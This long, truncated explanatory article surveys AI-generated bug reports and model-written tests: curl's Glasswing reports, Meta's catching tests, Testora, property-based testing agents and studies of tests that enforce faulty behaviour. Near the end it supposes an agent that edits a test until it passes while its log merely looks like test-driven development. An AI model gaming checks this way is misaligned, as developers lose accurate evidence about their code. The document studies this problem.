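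A month later, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl had received 45 vulnerability reports through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with its strongest models. Of the 34 reports Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

Anthropic puts the share of its findings that are real at 94.2%. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, questions how that figure accounts for duplicates and withdrawals. Of 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public register, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Thirty-four reports to one unusually well-checked project can't refute an average over thousands, but they show that a particular maintainer can learn rather little from the average.

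Poireault doesn't record how many of the 34 came with a working test. The 34 document a disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability, and probably also over severity, but not a case in which both sides saw the same failure and rated it differently. Neither Mozilla's nor Stenberg's account identifies such a case. The closest evidence is the first batch of 112 Firefox reports, which led to only 22 CVEs, but Anthropic had sent those in bulk without being confident that every crash mattered for security.

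Mozilla's rule would probably be harder to apply to curl. A browser has to safely handle any page on the web, so a page that corrupts its memory is almost automatically a security problem. Other programs use curl as a component, and their programmers choose what to pass to it. If only those programmers could supply the input that causes a crash, the crash may be a bug without being a vulnerability, and rerunning the test won't show whether it is one.

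### Who checks the findings

Someone has to check which reported bugs are real. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of them. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried checking AI bug findings themselves. Their pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone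 contacted the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of those fixes had reached a released version. The other 44 reports could still be correct, since some may have been waiting. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) says that 59 kernel bug reports from the same Microsoft tool led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs.

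A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could start. At that rate, the six projects would have needed 500 to 1,000 hours to review every thousand raw findings. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said the hard part was now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them.

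A reproducing test also helps with the repair, but only partly. Ben Asher and colleagues built tools that reran the crashing input after each proposed patch to check that the bug was gone, and separately ran regression tests. They needed both because a patch that deleted the whole feature would stop the crash too.

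## Disputes over whether a change was intended

Regression tests fail when a change alters existing behaviour, but most changes are supposed to alter something. Suppose the shop's manager rules that day 30 counts, and an engineer replaces `<` with `<=` in the refund function. An old test that expects a refusal on day 30 now fails, as it should. If an engineer made the same replacement in a pull request called "Make refund checks faster", the test would fail in the same way, but it would probably have found a bug, because the engineer meant only to make the checks faster.

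A crash detector can't catch this failure, because both versions of the function return an ordinary answer. Meta has built a system for failures of this kind. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works and what happened when the team took its results to engineers.

### From a change to a failing test

Meta's catching tests pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. Nobody can merge such a test along with the change, so the engineers either fix the change or throw the test away.

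Generating these tests takes a lot of computing, so the system runs overnight and looks only at pull requests that another program has flagged as risky. Suppose one of them lets the shop's customers return gifts without a receipt. The system would go through these steps:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary.
2. The model lists ways in which the change could go wrong. The new code might skip the 30-day limit for gifts, for example.
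3. It plants each of these faults in a copy of the old code, as in mutation testing.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty copy. One might check that the shop refuses a gift returned with a receipt on day 45.
5. The system runs these tests on the actual change. Any test that fails is a candidate catch.
6. Fixed rules and a panel of models score each candidate for how likely it is to have found a real bug.

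The planted faults are guesses, and the change may contain a different mistake. Becker and colleagues rely on decades of mutation-testing evidence that tests able to detect small planted faults also tend to detect real ones.

Meta also uses a cruder method that ignores the purpose of the change. It treats the change as a planted fault, and a model writes a test that distinguishes the new code from the old. The paper compares both methods with older tools that write tests without seeing the change.

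| Method | Tests | Candidate catches | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of writing regression tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| Tests for the old code | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| Tests for the old code that must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% |
| Tests for the old code, guided by planted faults | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Treating the change as a fault | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Inferring the purpose and its risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

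The paper's headline figures are the totals, 22,126 tests and 231 candidate catches. More than half of those tests came from the approach in the first row, which Meta dropped. The two methods that use the change produced 2,432 tests and 93 candidate catches.

Inferring the purpose of a change seems to help. It gave at least one candidate catch for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 4.0% for the cruder method. But a candidate catch is only a difference between old and new behaviour, so a tool could score well on this measure by producing tests that fail on deliberate changes.

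### Sorting bugs from false alarms

The rules add or subtract points for known patterns. A candidate loses points if the test simulates another component badly or requires the code to call some function a fixed number of times. It gains points if a value has switched from true to false although nobody edited the expression that defines it, or if the author described the change as refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does) and the behaviour changed anyway.

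The panel includes Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model gets the test, its error output, the change and the inferred purpose, and rates the likelihood of an unexpected bug as high, medium or low. The system takes the median rating. Llama also answers yes or no to whether there is an unexpected bug, and the system turns the probability of that answer into a separate score. If the inferred purpose is wrong, all the models start from the same error.

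Meta's engineers examined 600 candidates by hand to see how well this worked. The models were more than 98% precise in identifying false alarms, but this is less impressive than it sounds because almost all the candidates were false alarms, as Becker and colleagues point out in a footnote. If 588 of 600 candidates were false alarms, a program that labeled every candidate a false alarm would be right 98% of the time. They consider it more important that engineers could skip about 70% of the reviewing, and they believe this would not lose any real bugs.

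The rules and the two model scores hardly agree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reach 0.01 on which of 531 candidates are false alarms and −0.02 on which are real bugs. Becker and colleagues suggest that the three scores detect different things, but the scores could also be mostly noise.

To check whether the judges' scores were meaningful, the team compared changes that reviewers had accepted with changes that had been abandoned or sent back for more work. Candidates from the second group should look more like real bugs. Five of six comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction for tests from the cruder method, but only one of six did for tests from the purpose-based method. The evidence for the judges is therefore weakest on tests from the purpose-based method, which is Meta's more productive one. This may be partly due to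 small samples, and people abandon changes for many reasons besides bugs.

### The author as judge

From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team sent short chat messages to 41 engineers, asking whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug. (One sentence in the paper gives seven, but its 19.5% success rate matches eight.) The team analysed the bugs in detail and concluded that four would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers added defensive code in response to two of the others and abandoned the changes behind the last two.

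In the other 33 cases, nobody confirmed a bug. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 10% to 34%. The team had also picked the most promising candidates by hand before contacting anyone, so an automatic version might do worse.

The engineers first saw a message, typically that an expression used to be true and is now false, and were asked whether they expected this. They needed to look at the test only if the change surprised them. Becker and colleagues found that people answer such a question much faster than they can understand a test, and that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. Checking whether a large data structure should have changed its order can take far longer than checking a single true-or-false value, so the team estimates that it can tolerate about ten times as many false alarms of the simpler kind.

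Meta uses the test to show that the behaviour changed, which anyone can confirm by running it on both versions, and leaves a person to decide whether it should have changed. This seems a good way to use a test in an argument.

The person asked whether a change was intended is usually its author, who wants to merge it. Letting someone with a stake in the outcome settle the dispute seems like an obvious flaw. The team sometimes contacted the change's reviewers too, but the paper describes no case in which an author and a reviewer gave different answers.

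A change's author is still the best source on what it was meant to do, and may be the only source if the purpose isn't written down. An engineer who admits to being surprised is speaking against their own interest, so the eight confirmations are strong evidence. A reply that the change was expected is less credible, because it lets the engineer merge straight away. Some of the 33 may be real bugs that a busy author approved without checking carefully, but Meta's success rate counts all 33 as false alarms.

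When the delivery company DoorDash built a benchmark for AI code reviewers, it asked engineers to assess findings about pull requests they had written, compared their answers with an AI judge's, and re-examined the disagreements by hand. It found the human feedback "valuable but frequently wrong". Engineers missed valid issues, accepted weak claims and misread the context of old changes. In everyday use, authors also reject correct comments because a release is urgent or the fix would be too invasive. DoorDash doesn't give an error rate. Its engineers were judging whether problems were real, so the result doesn't show that authors misreport their own intentions. It does suggest that an author can reliably explain the purpose of a change and still misjudge its bugs.

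An intended change can also be wrong. Suppose the engineer at the shop deliberately excludes day 30 because it makes the code simpler. When asked whether the change was expected, the engineer truthfully says yes, so the manager, who wants day 30 to count, never hears about it. If an agent wrote the change, the engineer may never have thought about day 30 and would be making up an intention when asked.

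Meta's system is therefore good at catching accidents, where the code does something its author didn't want. Most arguments between two engineers start later, when a colleague objects to a change the author has already defended as deliberate. Asking the author again won't help much, so somebody with authority over the behaviour has to answer instead.

### Purposes that somebody wrote down

It is harder to adjust a change's stated purpose to fit a test result if that purpose is taken from what the engineer wrote before anyone ran the test. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a system that does this by reading the text of pull requests.

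A model writes up to 40 short programs that use the changed functions, and Testora runs each one on the code before and after the change. The programs need no expected results, because Testora only compares the two outputs. If they differ, it repeats the run to rule out random variation and trims the program to the lines that matter. A model then reads the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion, and answers five questions:

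- Is the difference noteworthy?
- Could it be due to randomness?
- Does the program use only public functions?
- Are its inputs legal?
- Does the new output match what the author intended?

Testora reports the difference only if all five answers point to an unintended change.

One pull request to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, was meant to let a function that estimates entropy accept more kinds of array. It also changed the function's answer for one list of 14 whole numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description suggested that the answers should change, and SciPy's developers merged the request without noticing that they had. They later confirmed the bug and fixed it.

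Pradel found 30 pull requests with unintended effects in four Python projects. Nineteen of them introduced bugs, and Pradel reported the 13 bugs that were still present. By March 2025, the developers had confirmed ten and fixed eight of those, and three reports were still open. The developers declined to fix one confirmed bug because it was unlikely to occur and the repair would affect a lot of code. The only question in that case was whether the bug was worth fixing, since nobody disputed the test or the intention.

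The other 11 pull requests fixed bugs by accident. One was described as a "minor refactor" but corrected the output of a faulty function. If asked whether the new output was expected, its author might honestly have said no, even though the output was right. An unintended change is worth looking at, but the lack of intent doesn't show which version is correct.

Pradel also measured how well the model recognises intentions, using 164 hand-sorted differences, 25 of them unintended. Testora found 60% of the unintended ones, and 58% of its warnings were correct. When asked only whether each difference was intended, the model found 91% of the unintended ones, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which was small even in 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But a better model still can't recover a purpose that nobody recorded, and if a description doesn't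 mention some behaviour, that is weak evidence that its author didn't intend to change it.

Documentation is another written source. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks there for rules. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs to try to find one that breaks it. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, wrote such rules for 100 Python packages. Its instructions allowed only properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. The agent produced 984 bug reports at about $5.56 each.

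Two of the researchers independently reviewed the same 50 reports, and their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their differences, they judged 56% of the reports to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The sample excluded the fifth of reports that a model had scored lowest, so the full set is probably somewhat worse. Of the 21 highest-scoring reports, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

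The researchers then reported five hand-picked bugs to the packages' maintainers. Three led to merged patches, and a patch for the fourth was awaiting a decision when the paper appeared. Maintainers rejected the fifth because the behaviour was intended.

One of the accepted reports concerned NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative ones. The distribution contains only positive numbers, so this was wrong whatever the programmer intended. The maintainers confirmed the bug and released a fix in version 2.3.4, according to Hypothesis, the project behind the testing tool that the agent used.

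The rejected report concerned a function in the python-dateutil package that calculates the date of Easter. The agent's rule was that Easter falls on a Sunday. But the function can also give the date in the older Julian calendar, and that date may not be a Sunday when read in the modern calendar. The maintainers explained that this was deliberate but agreed that it was confusing.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, calls maintainers "the ultimate arbiter of truth". It concludes that when code makes an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property a test should check. For its next reports, the team paid three experts to review each serious bug and dropped any that even one expert was unsure about.

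Sometimes the maintainers have already decided whether a behavior is intended. The agent reported that LookupDict, a class in the popular requests package, doesn't behave like a dictionary, Python's standard lookup table, although its name and code both suggest that it should. A maintainer had explained on GitHub in 2022 that the class was never meant to behave like one. The agent had internet access but filed the report anyway.

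### Asking before there is code to defend

TiCoder shows users generated tests and discards programs that conflict with their answers. It collects these answers earlier than Meta does, when users have asked for a program but haven't written one, so they have no code to defend.

TiCoder also has a useful way of choosing what to ask. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give each possible test a score based on how evenly it divides the candidate programs:

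```
score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)
```

In the refund dispute, a test for day 10 would score 0 and a test for day 30 would score 1.

The model's guess at the answer isn't reliable enough to replace the user's. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first evaluation of TiCoder, reported that the first test the system proposed matched the user's intent for 61% of problems in one benchmark and 73% in another. Models have improved greatly since then, but the 2024 user study is still interesting for how people responded to the tests.

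Lahiri describes the 15 participants as professional developers, but the study lists nine of them as academics. Each did three short tasks, which involved finding the correct program among five suggestions or deciding that there was none. The success rate rose from 40% to 84% when participants approved or rejected two generated tests before reading the suggestions. In a third version, participants saw only the test's input and supplied the result themselves, and 64% succeeded, which wasn't significantly better than 40%. Part of the improvement may have come from having fewer programs to read, since TiCoder had already removed one or two.

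One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer correctly approved it. When TiCoder hid the answer, half the participants gave 0 and half gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that if the test had wrongly shown 3, people might not have caught the mistake. Participants did reject wrong answers in another task, so they weren't approving everything.

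This also matters for Meta's method, because engineers who are shown the new behaviour in a message and asked whether it was expected can easily say yes. In a serious dispute, it may be better to have each engineer write down the result they expect from the input before anyone runs the code. This would take longer, and some engineers would make mistakes, but they would discover any disagreement about the requirement before they knew whose code the result favoured.

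If a user answers a question incorrectly, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran larger experiments in which a reference program answered in place of a person. The share of problems that models solved on the first attempt rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. But the reference program always answered correctly, unlike the people in the study.

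### Arguments in public

There doesn't seem to be a public thread in which a model-written test ended an argument between two named engineers, partly because companies such as Meta hold these conversations in private. The Easter report comes fairly close, but in that case the argument was decided against the test.

A December 2025 dispute among Linux developers is another near case. Sasha Levin was testing a new version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, when a test from an existing collection triggered a warning. Levin (2025) sent a diagnosis to Joanne Koong, whose recent work had exposed the problem. The accompanying patch, archived by the kernel-testing service syzbot, includes a credit to Claude Opus 4.5 for assistance.

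Koong thanked Levin for the detailed explanation. Matthew Wilcox, another kernel developer, pointed to the credit line. "So Sasha has produced a very convincingly worded writeup that's hallucinated," Wilcox (2025) wrote. Levin (2025) answered, "And spent a few hours trying to figure it out", and linked to the full log of the test run.

The argument resumed in February, when Koong (2026) explained to Wilcox how the fault could arise. The kernel might set aside a 16-kilobyte block of memory for a file of only 4 kilobytes. After reading the whole file, it would still count the rest of the block as unread. Koong's eventual fix, also archived by syzbot, stops the kernel from marking a block as up to date while it is still waiting for data. Levin's patch had proposed much the same remedy, and Koong credits Levin with the suggestion. But Koong attributes the bug to a different earlier change, so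 at least that part of the first diagnosis was not accepted.

The bug was real and a test had revealed it, but no model wrote that test. Wilcox was objecting to the explanation. The fix also credits another developer, Wei Gao, with reporting the problem and testing the repair.

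## Tests that confirm what the code already does

A payment card is valid until the end of the month printed on it. Zilberfeld (2026), in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken*, shows a function that gets this wrong, because it compares today's date with the first day of the month:

```
def is_expired(month, year, today):
    return date(year, month, 1) < today
```

This code treats a card marked 09/26 as expired by 2 September 2026. Zilberfeld asked a model for tests, and one of them checks that the card counts as expired on 16 September, which passes. The model's training text almost certainly included the real rule many times, but the test follows the different rule in the function it was given.

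The same thing happened to A and B when a model took the refund boundary from A's code. The usual procedure for generating tests makes it likely:

1. The model reads the code and works out what it returns for some input.
2. It writes that value into the test as the expected result.
3. A program runs the test on the same code.
4. If the test fails, the model revises it or the tool discards it.

The code can influence the outcome through copying, when the model takes the expected result from the code, and through filtering, when the tool keeps only tests that pass. Filtering can cause trouble even if the model copies nothing, because every test it keeps agrees with the code, whether or not the code is right. Suppose the model had correctly expected the card to be valid on 16 September. The test would have failed, the error message would have shown that the function returned `True`, and the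 easiest way to get a passing test would have been to change the expected result.

Augusto and colleagues examined the prompts that 20 research approaches give a model to generate expected test results. Three quarters of the approaches included the program under test, and 30% included a specification.

### When a copy is what engineers want

Suppose the shop is replacing a fifteen-year-old invoicing program whose author has left. Nobody knows why it rounds some totals down, but the accountants rely on the results. The engineers can record the old program's output for a thousand past orders, run the new program on the same orders, and check every difference. Some of the recorded totals may be wrong, but that's fine because nobody is using them to show that the old program was right.

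Test generators worked this way long before language models. EvoSuite, which uses evolutionary search to generate tests for Java programs, and Randoop, which generates tests partly at random, normally take their expected results from the program's current behavior. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* points out that this assumes the program is correct. If the program has a fault, these tools produce tests that expect the faulty behavior and fail when someone fixes it.

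*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sensibly distinguishes mature code, which generated tests can protect from accidental changes, from new code, where they are more likely to "bake in" errors. On 41 tasks from real Python projects, the tests found 13.5% of the bugs when the models had seen the corrected code and 7.1% when they had seen the faulty code. The gap between these percentages is more informative than either figure alone. Neither is a good guide to ordinary performance, because the models are old and only these 41 tasks, out of nearly a thousand, produced usable tests.

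Trouble starts when somebody treats the record as a verdict on whether the code is right.

### Planted faults in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measures how often generated tests expect buggy behavior in real projects. The researchers took 145 merged pull requests: 50 from SciPy, 50 from Qiskit (IBM's quantum computing toolkit) and 45 from pandas, a data analysis library. They chose changes that the projects' own tests didn't fully cover, because an engineer might well ask a model for more tests there.

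They then created 60,780 faulty versions of the code, each with one small edit to the changed code or its surroundings, such as a swapped arithmetic operator or an altered constant. They dropped any version whose fault the project's own tests detected, because reviewers would presumably have caught such a pull request. They also dropped any version whose fault a model couldn't expose within eight attempts when given both the correct and the faulty function. This removed edits that made no real difference to the program's behaviour.

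For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 played a careless engineer's assistant. It received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff, but never the correct version. It had to write a test that ran the changed lines, and it had up to six turns to make the test pass on the faulty code.

A normal tool would have thrown away any test that still failed at the end. The researchers kept these tests so that they could count them, and then ran every test on both versions:

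| Verdict on the test | SciPy (3,483 tests) | Qiskit (3,355 tests) | pandas (9,578 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Non-discriminating | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Most of the tests did not distinguish between the versions. Among the rest, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. The exact shares are uncertain because a few pull requests contributed many of the fault-enforcing tests (for SciPy, the 95% interval runs from 8.4% to 26.2%). Still, in 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

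One example comes from a SciPy function that takes an optional optimizer, a routine that searches for the best value. The original code checks whether the caller has left the optimizer out. The planted fault inverts that check, so a call with the default settings raises an error. The model wrote a test that makes this call and expects the error, so the test passes on the broken function and fails once the fault is fixed.

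A person would probably find it odd for a test to expect an error from a default call, since functions don't usually fail when called that way. Yet between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. A reviewer with little time could start by checking every generated test that expects an error, but this wouldn't be enough. Fault-enforcing tests were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing tests after the researchers excluded the ones that expected errors.

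The researchers also followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, replanting the same fault in each new version. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-test pairs lasted to the end, with the test still passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone rewrote the code containing the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault. Tests written by the projects' developers eventually caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy pairs, but in only 6% of those in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

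The 83% to 91% figure is less alarming than it sounds. A wrong expected result stays in a test until somebody edits the test or the code, so survival was likely. The faults were also never in the released software, so users had no chance to report them. The result still shows that ordinary development around a bad test rarely exposes it. When a user does report a bug and an engineer fixes it, the old test fails, which makes the fix look like the mistake.

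### The faulty version usually wins

Suppose A's pull request contains a fault, B proposes the correct version, and they agree to run both on a test that a model generated from A's code, ignoring any test that gives the same result on both versions. In the Luxembourg data, the faulty version passes and the correct one fails 587 times out of 677 in SciPy (87%), 281 out of 362 in Qiskit (78%) and 1,614 out of 2,069 in pandas (78%).

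An ordinary tool discards every test that still fails on A's code, so with one of those the faulty version would win every time.

These figures cover only cases where A is wrong. To judge how much a verdict should change anyone's mind, B would also need to know how often such tests favour A when A is right, which the study didn't measure. Suppose it is 95%. Across the three projects combined, the tests favoured A's version about 80% of the time when it was faulty. A win for A would then barely change the odds that A is right, while a win for B would lower them sharply. A test generated from a piece of code is therefore much stronger evidence when it contradicts that code than when it supports it, and filtering discards the stronger evidence.

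The results also depend heavily on whose code the model is given. If A and B each generate tests from their own versions, each will probably get passing tests and a reason to think the other is wrong.

The percentages may not apply directly to real disputes, because the faults were artificial and real mistakes are often less mechanical than a swapped operator. The researchers found that many of the fault-revealing tests concerned obvious and unrealistic faults, and they had kept only faults that a model could detect. They conclude that the fault-revealing share is probably too high, so B could fare even worse with real bugs.

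The researchers also used only one small model. A stronger model might identify a failing default call as a bug. The researchers suggest it might instead follow the instruction to produce a passing test more reliably, which would make the problem worse. They didn't test a stronger model, and either outcome seems possible.

Most importantly, the procedure made the tests more likely to pass. The study's results reflect both copying and filtering, and they don't show how much each contributed. If filtering is the main cause, tool builders could fix much of the problem by reporting failed tests instead of repairing them.

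### Copying without the filter

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment without the filter. Models could repair tests that wouldn't compile, but not tests that failed. The faults were also more natural, because the models had made them themselves. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, each attempted programming exercises from three standard collections. For each exercise, the researchers kept the subtlest wrong solution that still passed at least half of the reference tests, and then asked for tests.

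Tests detected 25% of the faults when a model wrote them in a new session from only the description of the exercise, but about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code. All five models did worse in the second case. Copying from the code therefore makes tests considerably weaker, even when nobody requires them to pass.

The description did little to keep the faulty code from misleading the model. When the model had both, detection was 13 percentage points lower on average than with the description alone. Giving it only the code lowered detection by just two more points. Once the models could see the code, they seem to have mostly ignored the description.

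Prompting the models to reason more carefully didn't help much either. Konstantinou and colleagues had them summarise the code first, reason step by step, or write tests and then check them against a list of questions. All three methods did worse than hiding the code. With the checking method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests but found fewer faults than it did with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone. Coverage was nearly always above 90% and didn't explain the differences.

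Tests written from the description caught the faulty behaviour more frequently than the other tests, even though they often reached it less frequently. The difference probably comes from the expected results. The other tests ran the program on an input that gave a wrong answer, then either accepted that answer or expected a different wrong one.

On one of the three collections, detection was still 11 to 14 points higher with descriptions alone, even with some of the detail removed, than with the full descriptions and the code together. This is encouraging for teams whose specifications are poor, but these were short exercises, and a vague sentence about an invoicing system leaves out far more than those descriptions did.

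A detection rate of 25% is still low. The faults were deliberately subtle, and the model writing the tests had already got the same exercise wrong, so it could easily repeat the mistake even without seeing the code.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* reports an earlier experiment on how models judge expected results that somebody else has written. The researchers showed GPT-5-mini correct assertions together with the surrounding code and documentation. It accepted 92% of the assertions when the code was correct and 65% of the same assertions when the code contained a planted fault. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, still relied on the code even when the researchers warned it that the code might be buggy.

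Names affected accuracy in that experiment. A developer called one test `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which more or less states the expected result. When the researchers replaced such names with `test0` and variable names with `var0` and `var1`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. So code can contain some evidence of what its author wanted, even where it does something else.

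Papadakis is an author of both these studies and of the one on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Results from a different group, Huang and colleagues, support the same conclusion.

### Tests that contradict the code

Models can also write tests that contradict the code they are given, and Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) found many that did in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*. They took short Java and Python programs for which a model could already write passing tests, and produced 22,374 variants. Some edits changed what the program did, usually in a single line, and others changed only its appearance. Eight models then wrote tests for the variants in new sessions, without seeing the originals.

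One program reads a list of strings and prints how many different ones it contains. The researchers changed it to skip the last string. GPT-5.2 saw only the changed program. It wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, but the program printed 9.

For each edit that changed a program's behaviour, the models were shown the changed program and asked to write tests that passed on it. Of the 119,163 tests they wrote, 23,977, or about a fifth, failed on the changed program. More than 99% of those failing tests passed on the original program, which the models hadn't been shown.

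Haroon and colleagues count this as a failure, which is right for their purpose because they treat each edit as a new requirement that the tests should follow. But if A had skipped the last string by accident, the same test would have revealed a fault, and B would have welcomed it. Whether each of these 23,737 tests is good or bad depends on whether somebody meant to make the change.

The results are broadly compatible with the evidence for copying. A model seems to combine what the code does with what programs of that kind normally do, and the programs in this study were solutions to public programming problems that models may well have seen in training. Counting different strings is a familiar task with an obvious answer. When the dispute is over a shop's refund policy, which has no obvious answer, a model that draws on thousands of other shops' policies is more likely to give B a plausible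 answer than the right one.

Evidence also suggests that models can work out the correct result despite seeing faulty code, if they are given an input that exposes the bug. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took tests that had exposed 36 real Java bugs and removed the expected results. They then showed two older models the faulty code and asked them to supply the missing results. When the models saw the whole faulty class, 54% of their answers produced tests that failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one.

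That is far better than the results from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, but the tests gave the models a lot of help. In one, a developer copies a list of permitted HTML attributes, adds an attribute to the original, and then examines the copy. A reader can easily guess that the copy shouldn't have changed. The developer had already done the hard part by suspecting a problem and choosing an input that would reveal it.

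An engineer in a dispute can do the same. B already knows that the argument is about day 30, so B can ask the model what should happen on day 30 instead of asking for tests of A's function. If B also tells the tool to report a failing test rather than repair it, the output could at least contradict A.

### Requirements without code

The simplest way to prevent copying is to withhold the code. Ma and Eisty did this in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, using ten bugs from a single Java library. For each bug, they compared the faulty and corrected versions, described the intended behaviour in ordinary language, and wrote a reference oracle. Five models then wrote oracles from the description, with only the names and types needed to make the oracles compile.

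Four of the five models agreed with the reference more often than with the program. DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, agreed with the reference 88.9% of the time and with the program 85.9% of the time. Gemma-3n, a small model, was the exception, agreeing with the reference 70.6% of the time and with the program 71.0% of the time.

A gap of three points is large for this comparison. The reference and the program agreed on about 96% of the test cases, so no model could have shown a gap of much more than four points. Where the requirement and the program differed, DeepSeek-V3 must have followed the requirement much more often than the program.

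This is what one would hope for, since the models couldn't read the program. They might have remembered it, because the library is public and popular, but if so, remembering it didn't affect them much. Ten bugs is a very small sample, and the researchers call the work a pilot. They also wrote the descriptions after seeing how each bug had been fixed, so the descriptions covered the disputed behaviour. Real requirements often leave such behaviour out, as A and B discovered.

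### People confirm their own work too

Programmers who test their own code have a similar problem called confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In the classic demonstration, in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase. Many people guessed that they had to go up by two, tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, learned each time that the numbers fitted, and announced the wrong rule. Trying 1, 2, 10 would have shown them their mistake.

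A programmer who believes a function works can easily do the same by testing it on the inputs it was written for. But programmers mostly go wrong in choosing the inputs. Someone who happened to try a 09/26 card on 16 September would see the function reject it and probably realise something was wrong. The model chose that input and then wrote down the wrong answer as the expected one.

### Writing the test first

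Many programmers would reply that this is why tests should come before code. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test for a feature that doesn't exist yet, watches it fail, then writes just enough code to make it pass. The expected result can't come from the code, because the code hasn't been written. Konstantinou and colleagues write that people largely attribute the method's success to this independence of tests from code, which reduces confirmation bias and makes programmers clarify what they want.

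Seeing the test fail is useful in itself, because a test that has never failed may be unable to fail. It might compare a value with itself, for example, or never run the function. If the test fails before the feature exists and passes afterwards, the new code probably made it pass.

The rise from 14% to 25% supports keeping the code out of the prompt, which is only one part of test-driven development. Konstantinou and colleagues call the better condition a test-driven workflow, but the faulty code already existed and the model just didn't see it. Nobody wrote code to satisfy the tests or watched them fail first. Separate measurements cover what happens when people instruct agents to follow the whole method.

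An agent can also go through all the steps without gaining much from them. Suppose it writes a test for `refund_allowed` before the function exists. The test fails because there is no such function. The agent then writes the function, the test passes, and the log shows a failure followed by a success, as the method requires. But any test that called the function would have failed before the function existed, including one with the wrong answer for day 30. The agent may also have changed the test to make it pass. If the whole cycle takes a few seconds and nobody looks at it, it gives little evidence that the test is correct.

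For the failure to be real evidence, a person would have to read the test before any code exists and decide whether the expected result is right. The test should then fail because the program gives the wrong answer, not because a name is missing, which may mean starting with an empty function that always returns a refusal. After the agent writes the code, someone has to check that the test hasn't changed. This is a good way to work, but it is slow, and many people use agents to go faster.

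When the code already exists, an engineer can get a similar effect by breaking it on purpose, checking that the test fails, and then undoing the change. This catches tests that can't fail, but not fault-enforcing tests, because those do fail when somebody changes the code they came from. The SciPy test that expected an error would pass this check, since even restoring the correct behaviour makes it fail.

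## How well models write tests

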